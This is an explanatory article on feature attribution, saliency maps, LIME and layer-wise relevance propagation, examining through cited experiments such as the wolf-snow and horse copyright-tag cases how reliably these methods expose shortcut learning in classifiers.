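# Feature importance, saliency maps and attention as evidence about how a model decides

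## What a tester asks of an explanation

Feature importance scores, saliency maps and attention displays are explainable AI methods for showing which parts of an input mattered to a machine-learning model. A bank might use them to find out which entries in a loan application lowered the applicant's score, and a hospital to find out which part of an X-ray led to a diagnosis. Most are post hoc explanations, produced after the model has been trained. Testers, who judge whether a model is fit for use, want them because a model can give right answers for wrong reasons, and ordinary accuracy tests often miss this.

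*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a classifier that recognises cars. The body of the car is a proper cue. A highway in the background is a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no proper connection with the task. In ordinary training, a model can learn to use the highway alone. It will then do well on test photographs from the same collection as the training photographs, but fail on photographs of cars in fields.

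In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 4,800 photographs of each, after deliberately putting a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs but only 20% of the cats. They measured AUROC, the chance that a model gives a random dog a higher "dog" score than a random cat (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The networks scored 0.92 on test images with the same pattern of watermarks, while networks that had never seen a watermark scored 0.90 on clean images. When the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs, the first group's score fell to 0.79 and the second group scored 0.87, so a tester who had only the earlier scores would have picked the worse model.

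Every photograph in that example had a label, so somebody could count the mistakes, but often there is no known right answer to check against. In software testing, a test oracle is the source that tells a tester what the result of a test should be, and Dussa-Zieger, Henschelchen and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Tester AI Testing (CT-AI) Syllabus*, call the difficulty of finding one the test oracle problem. The problem is older than machine learning. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) traces it to the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker, who wrote about "non-testable" programs in 1982. Machine learning makes it worse because people tend to use a model when they cannot write down the right answer. *Certified Tester AI-Testing Syllabus* (2026), the current syllabus from ISTQB, an international body that certifies testers, lists tasks too complex for a person to check and tasks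 where correctness is a matter of opinion. One workaround is to run several systems built for the same purpose and look for disagreements. That fails if the systems share the error, as two networks trained on the same highway photographs probably would.

Explanations appeal to testers because a tester who cannot check a model's answer may still be able to check how the model reached it. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes an engineer who receives a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. She doesn't know that the network relies on a tag the hospital prints on the image. A heat map with a bright patch over the tag would reveal the fault, provided she had good reason to trust the map.

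### What the methods produce

Here a model is a function f that takes a list of numbers, x = (x₁, …, x_d), and returns one number, the score. The score might be the probability that a borrower defaults or the strength of the "dog" output. Each entry in x is a feature, such as a column in a table, a pixel or region of an image, or a word in a text. An attribution for one prediction is a second list, with one number per feature. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes this list as distributing credit or blame for the prediction among the features.

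People usually read attributions for a table as a ranking, say income first and then age. For an image, they colour each pixel by its attribution to make a saliency map. Attention displays look similar but show attention weights instead. Many language models repeatedly mix information from several positions in a sequence of words, and an attention weight is the share that one position receives in one mixing step. A large model has hundreds of these steps, so a position's share in one of them does not measure its contribution to the final score. Attention displays still seem more direct than attributions because the model computes the weights itself while producing its output.

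Attributions are local, meaning that each concerns one input. Global feature importance measures how much a feature matters to the model over a whole dataset. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a network that predicts whether patients in critical care will survive. A global method gives age one score, while a local method gives it a separate score for each patient. The two can differ a lot without either being wrong. For example, a column recording a rare condition may decide the prediction for one patient in a thousand but rank very low in global importance.

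The choice of method also depends on the tester's access to the model. Some methods only feed the model altered inputs and record the outputs, so they work on a system that the tester has rented from a vendor and cannot open. Attention displays and most gradient-based methods require access to the model's internals.

### One word, several questions

For each feature, the gradient gives the rate at which the score changes when that feature alone changes by a tiny amount. If f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ − 2x₂, the gradient is (3, −2) everywhere, so raising x₁ by 0.01 raises the score by 0.03. In a linear model like this one, the gradient consists of the coefficients. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) treats the gradient as the natural counterpart of those coefficients for a neural network, where the gradient varies from input to input.

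They also give a one-feature example of what the gradient can miss. The function f(x) = min(x, 1) rises with x until x reaches 1, then stays flat. (They write it as a tiny network, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero.) At x = 2 the output is 1, and it is still 1 at 2.01 or 1.99, so the gradient is 0. But changing x from 2 to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0.

The variable x has no importance according to the gradient, but it accounts for the entire output when the comparison is with 0. Both calculations are correct, because the first measures the effect of a small change in x and the second measures the effect of replacing x with 0. Similarly, a loan applicant whose income is far above the bank's threshold would gain nothing from a small raise but would be refused the loan if they had no income.

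The 0 in that comparison is a baseline, the reference input (or set of inputs) to which we compare a prediction. The answer depends on the baseline, since x accounts for 0.6 of the output against a baseline of 0.4 but for nothing against a baseline of 1.5. An all-black picture is a common baseline for images. Sarpong and Commey list others, including the average of the data, a sample of training examples and a blurred copy of the image. None of these is right in general, so a score is hard to interpret without its baseline.

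A third question concerns accuracy over a dataset. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, build on a measure that the statistician Leo Breiman used in 2001. Take data with known labels and compute the model's average error. Then scramble one column, so that each row receives its value from some other row, and compute the error again. Their "model reliance" is the ratio

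MR(f) = (error with the feature scrambled) / (error with the data intact).

A ratio of 1 means that scrambling the feature left the error unchanged, and a ratio of 2 means that the error doubled. For example, a model might compute min(x, 1) on a dataset where half the rows have x = 0 and label 0 and half have x = 2 and label 1, except that one label in ten is wrong. The model errs on 10% of rows. Scrambling x makes its outputs unrelated to the labels, so it errs on 50% and the ratio is 5. If every row instead has x between 1 and 3, the model outputs 1 for each row before and after scrambling, so the ratio is 1. The measured importance of its only feature drops from very large to none, although the model is the same.

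Scrambling and setting to zero are both interventions, deliberate changes to the input or the model to see whether the output changes. Both can produce unrealistic inputs. Scrambling the age column in a table of patients will list some pregnant women as eighty years old, and pasting a grey square over part of a photograph produces an image unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that such off-distribution inputs can lower a model's score just by being strange. When that happens, the drop is poor evidence that the missing part mattered.

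### Faithful, plausible, and true of the world

Even when a tester has fixed the question, an explanation may be wrong and still look sensible. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithful explanations, which match what the model computes, from plausible ones, which convince people. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because nothing prompts the judge to doubt it.

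They make the stronger claim that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They also distrust studies in which users do better with explanations than without. As an example, they imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighting would have no connection with how the model works.

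If a saliency map for the arthritis network highlights the knee joint and a radiologist agrees with it, that agreement is evidence only that the map is plausible. The network relies on the tag, so a faithful map would have to highlight the tag, which would look absurd.

A tester can treat the heat map as a claim and check whether erasing the highlighted words changes the prediction while erasing the others leaves it the same. Erasure again creates inputs unlike those the model was trained on, and other checks rest on assumptions of their own. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, in which the verdict can vary with the task and the model. Jacovi and Goldberg propose dropping the yes-or-no verdict and asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or region of inputs. That seems right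 for testing, since a tester doesn't need a method that works everywhere.

A faithful explanation of a model can still mislead a reader who takes it as a description of the world. Haufe and colleagues describe a disease that is associated with high blood pressure but not with age. Blood pressure rises with age, so a good model needs the patient's age to judge whether a reading is high for that patient. Age therefore gets a substantial importance score, although age alone doesn't help predict who has the disease. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

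In their simplest version, y is the thing to predict, x₂ is unrelated to y, and x₁ = y − x₂. The perfect model is f = x₁ + x₂, which always returns y. Say y = 1 and x₂ = 3, so x₁ = −2 and the output is 1. If a tester edits the input and changes only x₂, to 4, the output becomes 2, which shows that the model depends on x₂. But if x₂ changes to 4 in reality, x₁ drops to −3 and the output is still 1.

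Haufe and colleagues conclude that most popular attribution methods are unfit for checking models, because they give weight to features with no statistical link to the target. One can accept the example without accepting all of this conclusion. A tester checking what happens if the age column is corrupted needs to know that the model depends on age. But a high score for age, sex or race is not enough to conclude that the model treats it as a risk factor.

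### Hits and false alarms

An explanation that is supposed to reveal faults can be judged like a medical test, by its hit rate and its false-alarm rate. The hit rate is how often it signals a fault in models that have it, and the false-alarm rate is how often it signals that fault in models that don't. A method that highlighted the hospital tag in every image, whatever the model, would have a hit rate of 100%, but it would be useless because its false-alarm rate would also be 100%.

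A hypothetical example shows how much false alarms matter. Suppose 100 of 1,000 networks rely on the tag, and a saliency method flags 90 of them. If it also flags 85% of the 900 sound networks, it raises 765 false alarms, and a flagged network has about an 11% chance of being faulty, compared with 10% before the test. If it flags only 5% of the sound networks, it raises 45 false alarms, and the chance is two in three. A published demonstration in which a map exposes a known shortcut provides one hit but no information about the false-alarm rate.

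*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) formalizes this way of thinking. Its theorem covers methods whose scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, and which, when a model is a sum of one-feature functions, score each feature by its own function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most widely used methods, meet both conditions. If a tester uses such scores to learn how a model responds to changes near a given input, then for any reasonably flexible class of models, the hit rate she can guarantee is no higher than the worst false-alarm rate she risks. She could guarantee as much by guessing. The small example shows why. Near x = 2, the function min(x, 1) and a function that always returns 1 behave identically. But against a baseline of 0, x gets a score of 1 for the first function and 0 for the second,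 because the functions differ far from 2.

That is a worst case over all possible models, and the methods might do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues checked on five tabular and three image datasets, and SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in nearly every case. Plain gradients and other local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but nothing did well on images. These experiments tested small changes, within 10% of a feature's range, while SHAP compares the input with a distant baseline, so a defender of SHAP could fairly object that they don't test what it measures. But people do interpret SHAP scores in the way the experiments tested. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took scores near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival.

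They recommend querying the model directly with a behavioural test, which judges a model only by its outputs on chosen inputs. To learn whether ten watermark pixels affect the score, a tester changes those pixels many times and checks whether the score changes. They calculate that roughly 20,000 queries would catch over 90% of sensitive models with no false alarms, provided the output cannot change faster than the input does. However, the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features, and the tester has to know which pixels to change. The engineer with the arthritis network doesn't know this, so an explanation might still help her by pointing to something she would never have thought to test.

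A tester cannot learn from ordinary models whether it does so reliably. Sundararajan and colleagues show a picture of a cabbage butterfly in which the attribution also falls on the leaf. The network may use the leaf to recognise the butterfly, or the method may be at fault, and they found no experiment that could tell which. This is the test oracle problem again, now applied to the explanation. Testers can avoid it by using models whose true behaviour is already known. Adebayo and colleagues plant a fault by training a network on images with a tag added to one class. They then add the tag to clean images and count how often the prediction switches to that class. They also train sound networks for comparison, so that they can measure a false-alarm rate.

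Clark and colleagues tested five attribution methods on networks trained on images of cats and dogs. All five highlighted a watermark in the networks that had learned to exploit it, but they also highlighted it in networks trained with the watermark equally common on both animals, and in networks trained on images without watermarks. Testing only the first group would have made the methods look successful. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained over 45% of the variation in how much importance that area received, while whether training had tied the watermark to one of the animals explained at most 3%.

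This result is damaging for anyone using the maps to find shortcuts, but the watermark did slightly affect the networks trained without it. They scored 0.90 on clean images and 0.87 when half the images carried the watermark, so a map that highlighted it was not entirely wrong. The map gave a false alarm if the tester was looking for a learned shortcut, but arguably a hit if the tester wanted to know whether the watermark affects the output at all.

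## LIME and the wolf classifier that relied on snow

In one well-known case, explanations did help people find a shortcut. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They chose its 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and turns the total into a probability. Its features came from an early layer of Google's Inception image network. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal's colour, position or pose.

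The researchers showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning. Eight were right. In the other two, the classifier mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same pictures with explanations from LIME, the method the paper introduced, and answered the questions again. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had named snow, the background or something equivalent.

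Before the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier and 12 named snow. Afterwards 3 trusted it and 25 named snow. (Since 25 and 3 add up to more than 27, at least one student named snow and trusted the classifier anyway.)

### How LIME works

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) approximates a model with a much simpler one that only has to be accurate for variations on a single input. LIME needs only the original model's outputs. For an image, the steps are as follows.

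1. Split the image into regions of similar colour, called superpixels. A photograph might have about 60.
2. Make altered copies of the image, switching regions off at random by painting over them.
3. Run the model on each copy and record its score for the class of interest, such as "wolf".
4. Give each copy a weight, which is smaller the more the copy differs from the original.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the scores from which regions were on. Its coefficients are the explanation.

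Let f be the model, x the original image and z an altered copy, and let z′ be a list of ones and zeros showing which regions of z are on. LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g), where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

The sum runs over all the copies. D is a measure of distance, and σ is the kernel width, which sets how quickly the weight π falls as copies get further from the original. The last term, Ω, penalises complicated explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues made it infinite for any g that uses more than K regions, so the explanation has at most K entries. By default, the standard LIME software instead uses ridge regression, which keeps all the regions but pulls their coefficients towards zero (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021, *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*).

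Suppose a picture of a husky has only two regions, the animal and the snow, and that each region switched off divides a copy's weight by four. With invented scores, and no penalty, the calculation looks like this:

| Animal | Snow | Model's "wolf" score | Weight | Linear model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 0.90 | 1 | 0.88 |
| off | on | 0.80 | 1/4 | 0.86 |
| on | off | 0.20 | 1/4 | 0.26 |
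| off | off | 0.50 | 1/16 | 0.24 |

The best fit is g = 0.24 + 0.02 × animal + 0.62 × snow, so LIME's explanation is that the snow produced the "wolf" score and the animal hardly mattered. The linear model is badly wrong about the blank picture, but that picture has little weight in the fit. With two regions, LIME could try all four combinations, but sixty regions allow about 10¹⁸, so the software draws a random sample of 1,000 by default.

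### What the experiment established

The number of students who named snow doubled, which is a large effect even in a group of 27. Some of the increase may have come from asking the students twice, and no control group looked at the pictures again without explanations. Students could also spot the snow pattern from the pictures alone, because both of the classifier's mistakes fitted it. Twelve had done so before seeing the explanations, although they also suggested other patterns.

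The fault was also very easy to find, because snow is large, visible and easy to name. A tester would find it much harder to spot a model's reliance on a blurred background or a slight difference between two scanners.

A more serious gap is that the students never saw explanations of a sound classifier, so the experiment did not measure how often they would wrongly suspect one of relying on snow. LIME might have highlighted some snow for a sound classifier too, just as the methods Clark and colleagues tested highlighted watermarks in networks that had not learned to use them.

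Ribeiro and colleagues said that they had planted the fault and that their sample was small, but they still concluded that explanations help people see when and why not to trust a classifier. The case has since become a standard example. *A survey of Identification and mitigation of Machine Learning algorithmic biases* (2022) presents it as a typical case of undesired bias in image analysis. Adebayo and colleagues list it among the demonstrations that made explanations seem effective at detecting shortcuts. They then tested whether explanations deserve that reputation, using sound models and faults that participants had not been told about.

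The same paper has a stronger experiment that attracts less attention, on a classifier that distinguishes newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. Ribeiro and colleagues did not plant the flaw in this classifier. It was right on 94.0% of held-out posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which comes from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. They trained a second classifier after removing many such words. It scored lower than the first on the newsgroup posts, at 88.6%, but higher on web pages collected separately, at 69.0% against 57.3%.

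Crowd workers with no expertise in machine learning compared explanations of the two classifiers side by side and were good at picking the one that did better on the web pages. Accuracy on the held-out posts would have led a tester to pick the other one. But the workers knew they had to choose one of two models, whereas a tester usually has a single model and has to decide whether its explanation looks bad enough to reject it.

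### Random samples and the kernel width

Because LIME draws its copies at random, two runs on the same image can give different explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues called the method "fairly robust to sampling noise". In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) ran LIME ten times on each of 100 photographs, changing only the random seed, and compared the 20 highest-scoring regions from each run. With a kernel width of 0.25, two runs shared roughly 11 of their top 20 regions even with over 2,000 samples, a Jaccard index (the number of regions on both lists divided by the number on either) of about 0.4.

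Tan and colleagues attribute the problem to the weights. At that width, a copy with one region off has a weight of about 10⁻⁷, and a copy with 10 of 20 regions off has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. The copies have so little effect on the fit that the ridge penalty pulls every coefficient close to zero, and the ranking depends largely on chance.

Those figures depend on how distance is measured. Tan and colleagues used straight-line distance for D, as the original paper suggests for images, but the software uses cosine distance by default. By Garreau and Mardaoui's formula for the default, a copy with half its regions off has a weight of about 0.5. Default LIME is much steadier. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) ran it ten times on each of 100 photographs and measured how well the rankings agreed, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.889, although they compared only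 the ten regions with the largest average scores, which is an easier test. A tester who follows the original paper's advice on distance but leaves the width at 0.25 could get mostly noise without any warning.

As a remedy, Tan and colleagues propose drawing the copies close to the original, instead of drawing them from everywhere and discounting most of them. In theory this gives the same explanation with far fewer samples, and they report stable results with 200 to 400 samples. At a width of 0.25, however, their formula switches each region off about once in nine million draws. For a photograph with 60 regions, all 400 copies would almost certainly be identical to the original, so agreement between runs would mean very little. At a width of 1, where regions do get switched off, the index for the top 20 was between 0.53 and 0.73.

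The kernel width also changes what LIME measures. In the husky example, giving all four pictures equal weight changes the animal's coefficient from 0.02 to −0.10, while a very narrow kernel brings it close to +0.10. Whether the animal counts for or against "wolf" therefore depends on a setting that isn't part of the model. *Locally Invariant Explanations* (2022) has a similar example, in which the width hardly affects the scores deep inside a class but changes them greatly near the boundary between classes.

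There is no generally accepted way to choose the kernel width. Visani, Bagli and Chesani, in *OptiLIME* (2020), found that a wider kernel makes explanations more stable but worsens the linear model's fit, and they propose tuning the width to balance the two. *BayLIME* (2020) describes the usual practice as trying several settings and seeing whether the explanations make sense. This favours plausible explanations, so a tester could easily discard the one that revealed an absurd shortcut. *Green LIME* (2025) still treats the choice as unsettled.

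A tester can at least measure the variation between runs with little computation. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found that estimates of LIME's stability depended little on the number of runs, though using only five mildly distorted them on one dataset. Fixing the random seed makes a result reproducible, but it hides the variation without removing it.

### Regions and fill colours

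LIME can give credit only to whole regions of an image, so its explanations depend on how the image is split. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) used LIME to explain a classifier's predictions on scanned invoices, budgets and forms. They measured agreement between runs by rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.432 with quickshift, the software's default splitting method, and 0.792 with SLIC, both designed for natural photographs. A plain grid of 16 rectangles reached 0.975, largely because LIME had far fewer coefficients to estimate from the same number of samples.

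A grid that coarse shows little about where on the page the evidence lies. Telnoff and colleagues got better results with regions that followed the blocks of text. Agreement was 0.933, and when they started with a blank page and revealed regions in order of importance, the model's score rose faster than with the grid.

Using text blocks as regions also revealed a shortcut that nobody had planted. Many documents in this collection carry identification codes that indicate their class, and Telnoff and colleagues cite earlier work in which models lost substantial accuracy once the codes were obscured. With text blocks, LIME ranked the code first in 15 of the 60 documents they checked. With SLIC, the code was in the top five for only 5 of those 15, and its average rank in the other ten was about 39. The codes are small, and SLIC tended to merge them with the surrounding background. The wolf experiment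 could not have exposed this weakness, because snow takes up whole regions of a photograph.

LIME can also give an important feature low scores when the feature is split across several regions. Garreau and Mardaoui analysed a detector that outputs 1 only if every pixel of some shape is lit. If the shape lies within one region, that region correctly scores 1. If it is spread over p regions, each scores about 1/2^(p−1) when the kernel is wide, because switching a region off changes the output only if the other p − 1 are on. A shape spread over four regions gives four scores of about 1/8, which are easy to miss even though the detector depends entirely on the shape.

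LIME switches a region off by painting it a baseline colour, and the region's score depends on which colour is used. Ribeiro and colleagues used grey, whereas the software's default is each region's own average colour. Garreau and Mardaoui show that, for a linear model, a region's score is the sum, over its pixels, of the model's coefficient times the difference between the pixel and the baseline. If the pixels are close to the baseline, the score is near zero however much the model relies on the region. Snow painted its own average colour is still close to white, so a tester who repeated the wolf experiment with the default might find that snow scored almost nothing, unless the classifier was responding to its texture.

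Tan and colleagues compared the default fill colour with black, white, red, blue and yellow. Even with over 2,000 samples, the most important region was the same in fewer than 70% of comparisons. Lindl and colleagues tried eight rules for choosing the colour on a photograph that a network had labelled "band-aid", and the band-aid did not rank first under any of them. Patches of flat colour also make the copies unlike the images the model was trained on, so a developer who wants to deceive LIME can build a model that detects such copies and behaves well only on them.

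Lindl and colleagues instead fill the gaps with inpainting, in which a second network generates a realistic background. This did rank the band-aid first, and the altered photographs were much closer to real ones by a standard measure of image quality. But inpainting can undo the removal. When a region missed the edges of some rose hips, the network painted the rose hips back in, and the classifier's confidence stayed high. Widening the gap by eight pixels solved the problem in that picture, but it also makes neighbouring regions overlap, so their scores are harder to separate. Agreement between runs fell slightly, from 0.889 to 0.852, and each explanation took about 12 seconds instead of 4.

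## Relevance propagation and the horse classifier that relied on a copyright tag

*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a shortcut that got into a set of photographs by accident, unlike the snow shortcut, which Ribeiro and colleagues planted. (Clever Hans was a horse that answered sums correctly by watching people's reactions.) Researchers used the set, PASCAL VOC 2007, for years to compare programs for recognising 20 kinds of object. About a fifth of the horse pictures among its 9,963 photographs carry a copyright tag at the bottom or bottom left, because they come from the same website of horse photographs.

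*Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015), which first reported the problem, compared two classifiers. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type that turns small patches of texture into a long list of statistics and adds them up with weights. The other was a neural network that had already learned from ImageNet, a much larger collection of pictures. The paper gives the average precision of each, a score out of 100 for how well a classifier ranks pictures of an object above other pictures. On horses, the Fisher vector classifier scored 80.45 and the network 81.60. On sheep, the network was ahead by about 25 points, so a tester would have thought the older classifier unusually good at horses.

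The network's heat maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's were brightest in the bottom left corner. When the researchers looked closely at that corner, they found the copyright tag.

### How layer-wise relevance propagation works

The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. Unlike LIME, LRP requires access to the model's internals. It starts from the output score and works back one layer at a time. Each unit divides the share of the score it receives among its inputs, in proportion to how much each input contributed to that unit. The shares are called relevances, and those that reach the pixels form the attribution.

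Let aᵢ be the output of unit i and wᵢⱼ the weight on its connection to unit j in the next layer, so that i contributes zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ to j. The basic rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ.

The fractions for each unit j add up to 1, so the total relevance is the same in every layer and equals the model's score. This property is called conservation.

Take an invented network with two inputs, tag = 1 and horse = 2, and two hidden units, A and B, which turn negative totals into zero:

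- A = 3 × tag + 0.5 × horse = 3 + 1 = 4
- B = −1 × tag + 1.5 × horse = −1 + 3 = 2
- score = 3 × A + 1 × B = 12 + 2 = 14

Going backwards, A receives 12 and B receives 2. They divide these amounts as follows:

| Input | From A | From B | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | 3/4 × 12 = 9 | −1/2 × 2 = −1 | 8 |
| Horse | 1/4 × 12 = 3 | 3/2 × 2 = 3 | 6 |
| Total | 12 | 2 | 14 |

The relevances add up to the score, but they don't always match the effect of removing an input. Setting the tag to 0 lowers the score by 8, equal to its relevance, but setting the horse to 0 lowers it by only 5, because B's total becomes negative and B outputs zero.

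Other rules also conserve the total. If B passes relevance only to inputs that raised its output, the tag gets 9 and the horse 5. If both hidden units split their relevance equally between the inputs, each input gets 7, which gives no information about how the network works. Bach and colleagues point out that conservation does not guarantee a unique or meaningful answer. Sarpong and Commey note that for ReLU networks without constant terms, a standard form of LRP gives the same result as multiplying each input by its gradient. Here the gradient is (8, 3), which again gives 8 and 6.

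The basic rule also becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If a unit's inputs contribute 5 and −4.9, the total is 0.1, and they receive 50 and −49 times the unit's relevance. For the Fisher vector classifier, *Analyzing Classifiers* used a version that enlarges the denominator, which limits these multipliers but breaks conservation. The researchers chose it because it did best in a test where they altered the highest-scoring parts of an image first and measured how quickly the classifier's score fell. The horse maps therefore did not add up exactly to the score. The evidence for them came from this test and the experiments on the tag. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) cites work showing that explanations from other propagation rules can stop being specific to the task under certain conditions.

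### Editing the photographs

To test whether the Fisher vector classifier relied on the copyright tag, the researchers edited the tag out of a horse photograph. The classifier no longer recognised the horse. The relevance in the corner of the map disappeared, and the rest of the map stayed the same. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the classifier changed its prediction to "horse".

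Removing the tag would have been weaker evidence on its own, because any edit can lower a score by making a picture look odd. Adding the tag to a picture of a car was a stronger test, because oddness alone is unlikely to make a classifier label a car as a horse. The neural network also served as a control, since removing the tag hardly changed its prediction.

These edits covered only a few example pictures, and Lapuschkin and colleagues describe changed decisions rather than an average change in score. They also compared results on test pictures of horses with and without the tag. The Fisher vector classifier found a considerably larger share of the horses in tagged pictures, while the network found about the same share in both groups. If the tagged pictures had been easier for some other reason, the network should have done better on them too.

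The researchers used the heat map to form a hypothesis that nobody had suspected, then confirmed it with edited images. This is a stronger result than the wolf experiment's, but it doesn't show how often heat maps lead to such discoveries. Adebayo and colleagues found that people often miss shortcuts they haven't been told about. The problem with the tag wasn't limited to Fisher vectors, since *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) also found strong relevance on it in a network whose weights are probability distributions.

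### Sorting heat maps into groups

Somebody had to look at the right maps to find the tag. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that checking maps one at a time cannot establish that a model consistently avoids shortcuts. Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to cover a whole dataset. They compute a map for every picture in a class, shrink each map to a grid of 20 by 20 cells, and link it to the few others it most resembles. If a classifier relies on a tag in the corner of some pictures, the maps for those pictures will be bright in that corner and linked mostly to one another.

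The number of groups can be read from a matrix. Let W contain a 1 for each linked pair of maps and a 0 for every other pair, and let D list on its diagonal how many links each map has. The matrix L = D − W has one eigenvalue of 0 for each group that is completely separate from the others. For example, four maps linked as two separate pairs give the eigenvalues 0, 0, 2 and 2. One link between the pairs joins them into a single group, and the second eigenvalue rises from 0 to about 0.59. Real groups usually have some links between them, so analysts look for several eigenvalues near 0 followed by a jump. (Lapuschkin and colleagues used a rescaled version of L, which allows comparisons between classes of different sizes.)

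For the Fisher vector classifier, the horse maps fell into four groups. One highlighted the horse and rider, another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment, and two highlighted the tag, one in portrait images and one in landscape images. The network's horse maps formed a single group. The photographs themselves also formed a single group, so grouping them without the maps would not have exposed the tag. Of the 20 classes, "horse" had the lowest second eigenvalue for the Fisher vector classifier, so a tester who knew nothing about the tag would have had reason to check that class first.

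The researchers already knew about the tag, so the horse result was a check against a known answer. SpRAy also found a pattern they had missed when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand. For the neural network that had looked sound on horses, it identified a group of aeroplane maps with high relevance along the top and bottom edges. The network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had padded its training photographs by copying pixels outward from the edges, which often produced plain blue bands in pictures of aeroplanes.

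They tested this by making the pictures square in other ways. On aeroplane pictures, every alternative lowered the average "aeroplane" score, and random noise lowered it most. On pictures without aeroplanes, sky-blue bands raised the score. Plain bands had a larger effect on the roughly 3,800 wide pictures, where they go at the top and bottom, than on the roughly 900 upright ones, where they go at the sides. These tests are better evidence than the horse edits because they cover thousands of pictures and several interventions. The fault was also milder, since the network did not mainly depend on the bands to recognise aeroplanes.

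SpRAy automates only the grouping of relevance maps, although Lapuschkin and colleagues write that it summarises a classifier's strategies "without any human interaction". A person still had to look at the maps and photographs in each group, notice what they had in common, and decide whether it was a proper cue. That decision can require expert knowledge. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025), which applied SpRAy to brain scans, cautions that the features it highlights may or may not be clinically relevant.

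Grouping also depends on where the relevance falls. The tag formed two groups because its position differed between upright and wide pictures. A shortcut whose position varied from picture to picture might not form a group. *Finding and removing Clever Hans* extends SpRAy to larger datasets and proposes ways to reduce a model's reliance on the shortcuts SpRAy finds.

### Models trained without labels

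Many image classifiers now start from a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that someone else has trained, often without task-specific labels. A shortcut in the foundation model can spread to every classifier built on it. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024 preprint; paper published in 2025), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues used an extension of LRP to look for such shortcuts.

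These models turn each image into a list of numbers. To measure how similar two images are, one multiplies their lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The extension, BiLRP, runs LRP on every entry for both images and multiplies the relevances, which gives each pair of regions a score. Suppose one entry is 3 for the first X-ray and 4 for the second, and printed text contributes 2 of the 3 and 3 of the 4. The entry adds 3 × 4 = 12 to the similarity, and the two pieces of text account for 2 × 3 = 6 of that.

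Kauffmann and colleagues built a COVID-19 classifier on PubMedCLIP, a foundation model for medical images. Its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. It classified every test image from a large US National Institutes of Health collection correctly, but its accuracy was only 75.2% on images from the other source, a collection hosted on GitHub. It misclassified 10 of the 25 GitHub X-rays without COVID-19 as COVID-19, a false alarm rate of 40% on a small sample. BiLRP showed that PubMedCLIP treated pairs of COVID-19 X-rays as similar because both had text printed on them. This could explain the false alarms, but the accuracy gap would also appear if the classifier relied on some other difference between the sources.

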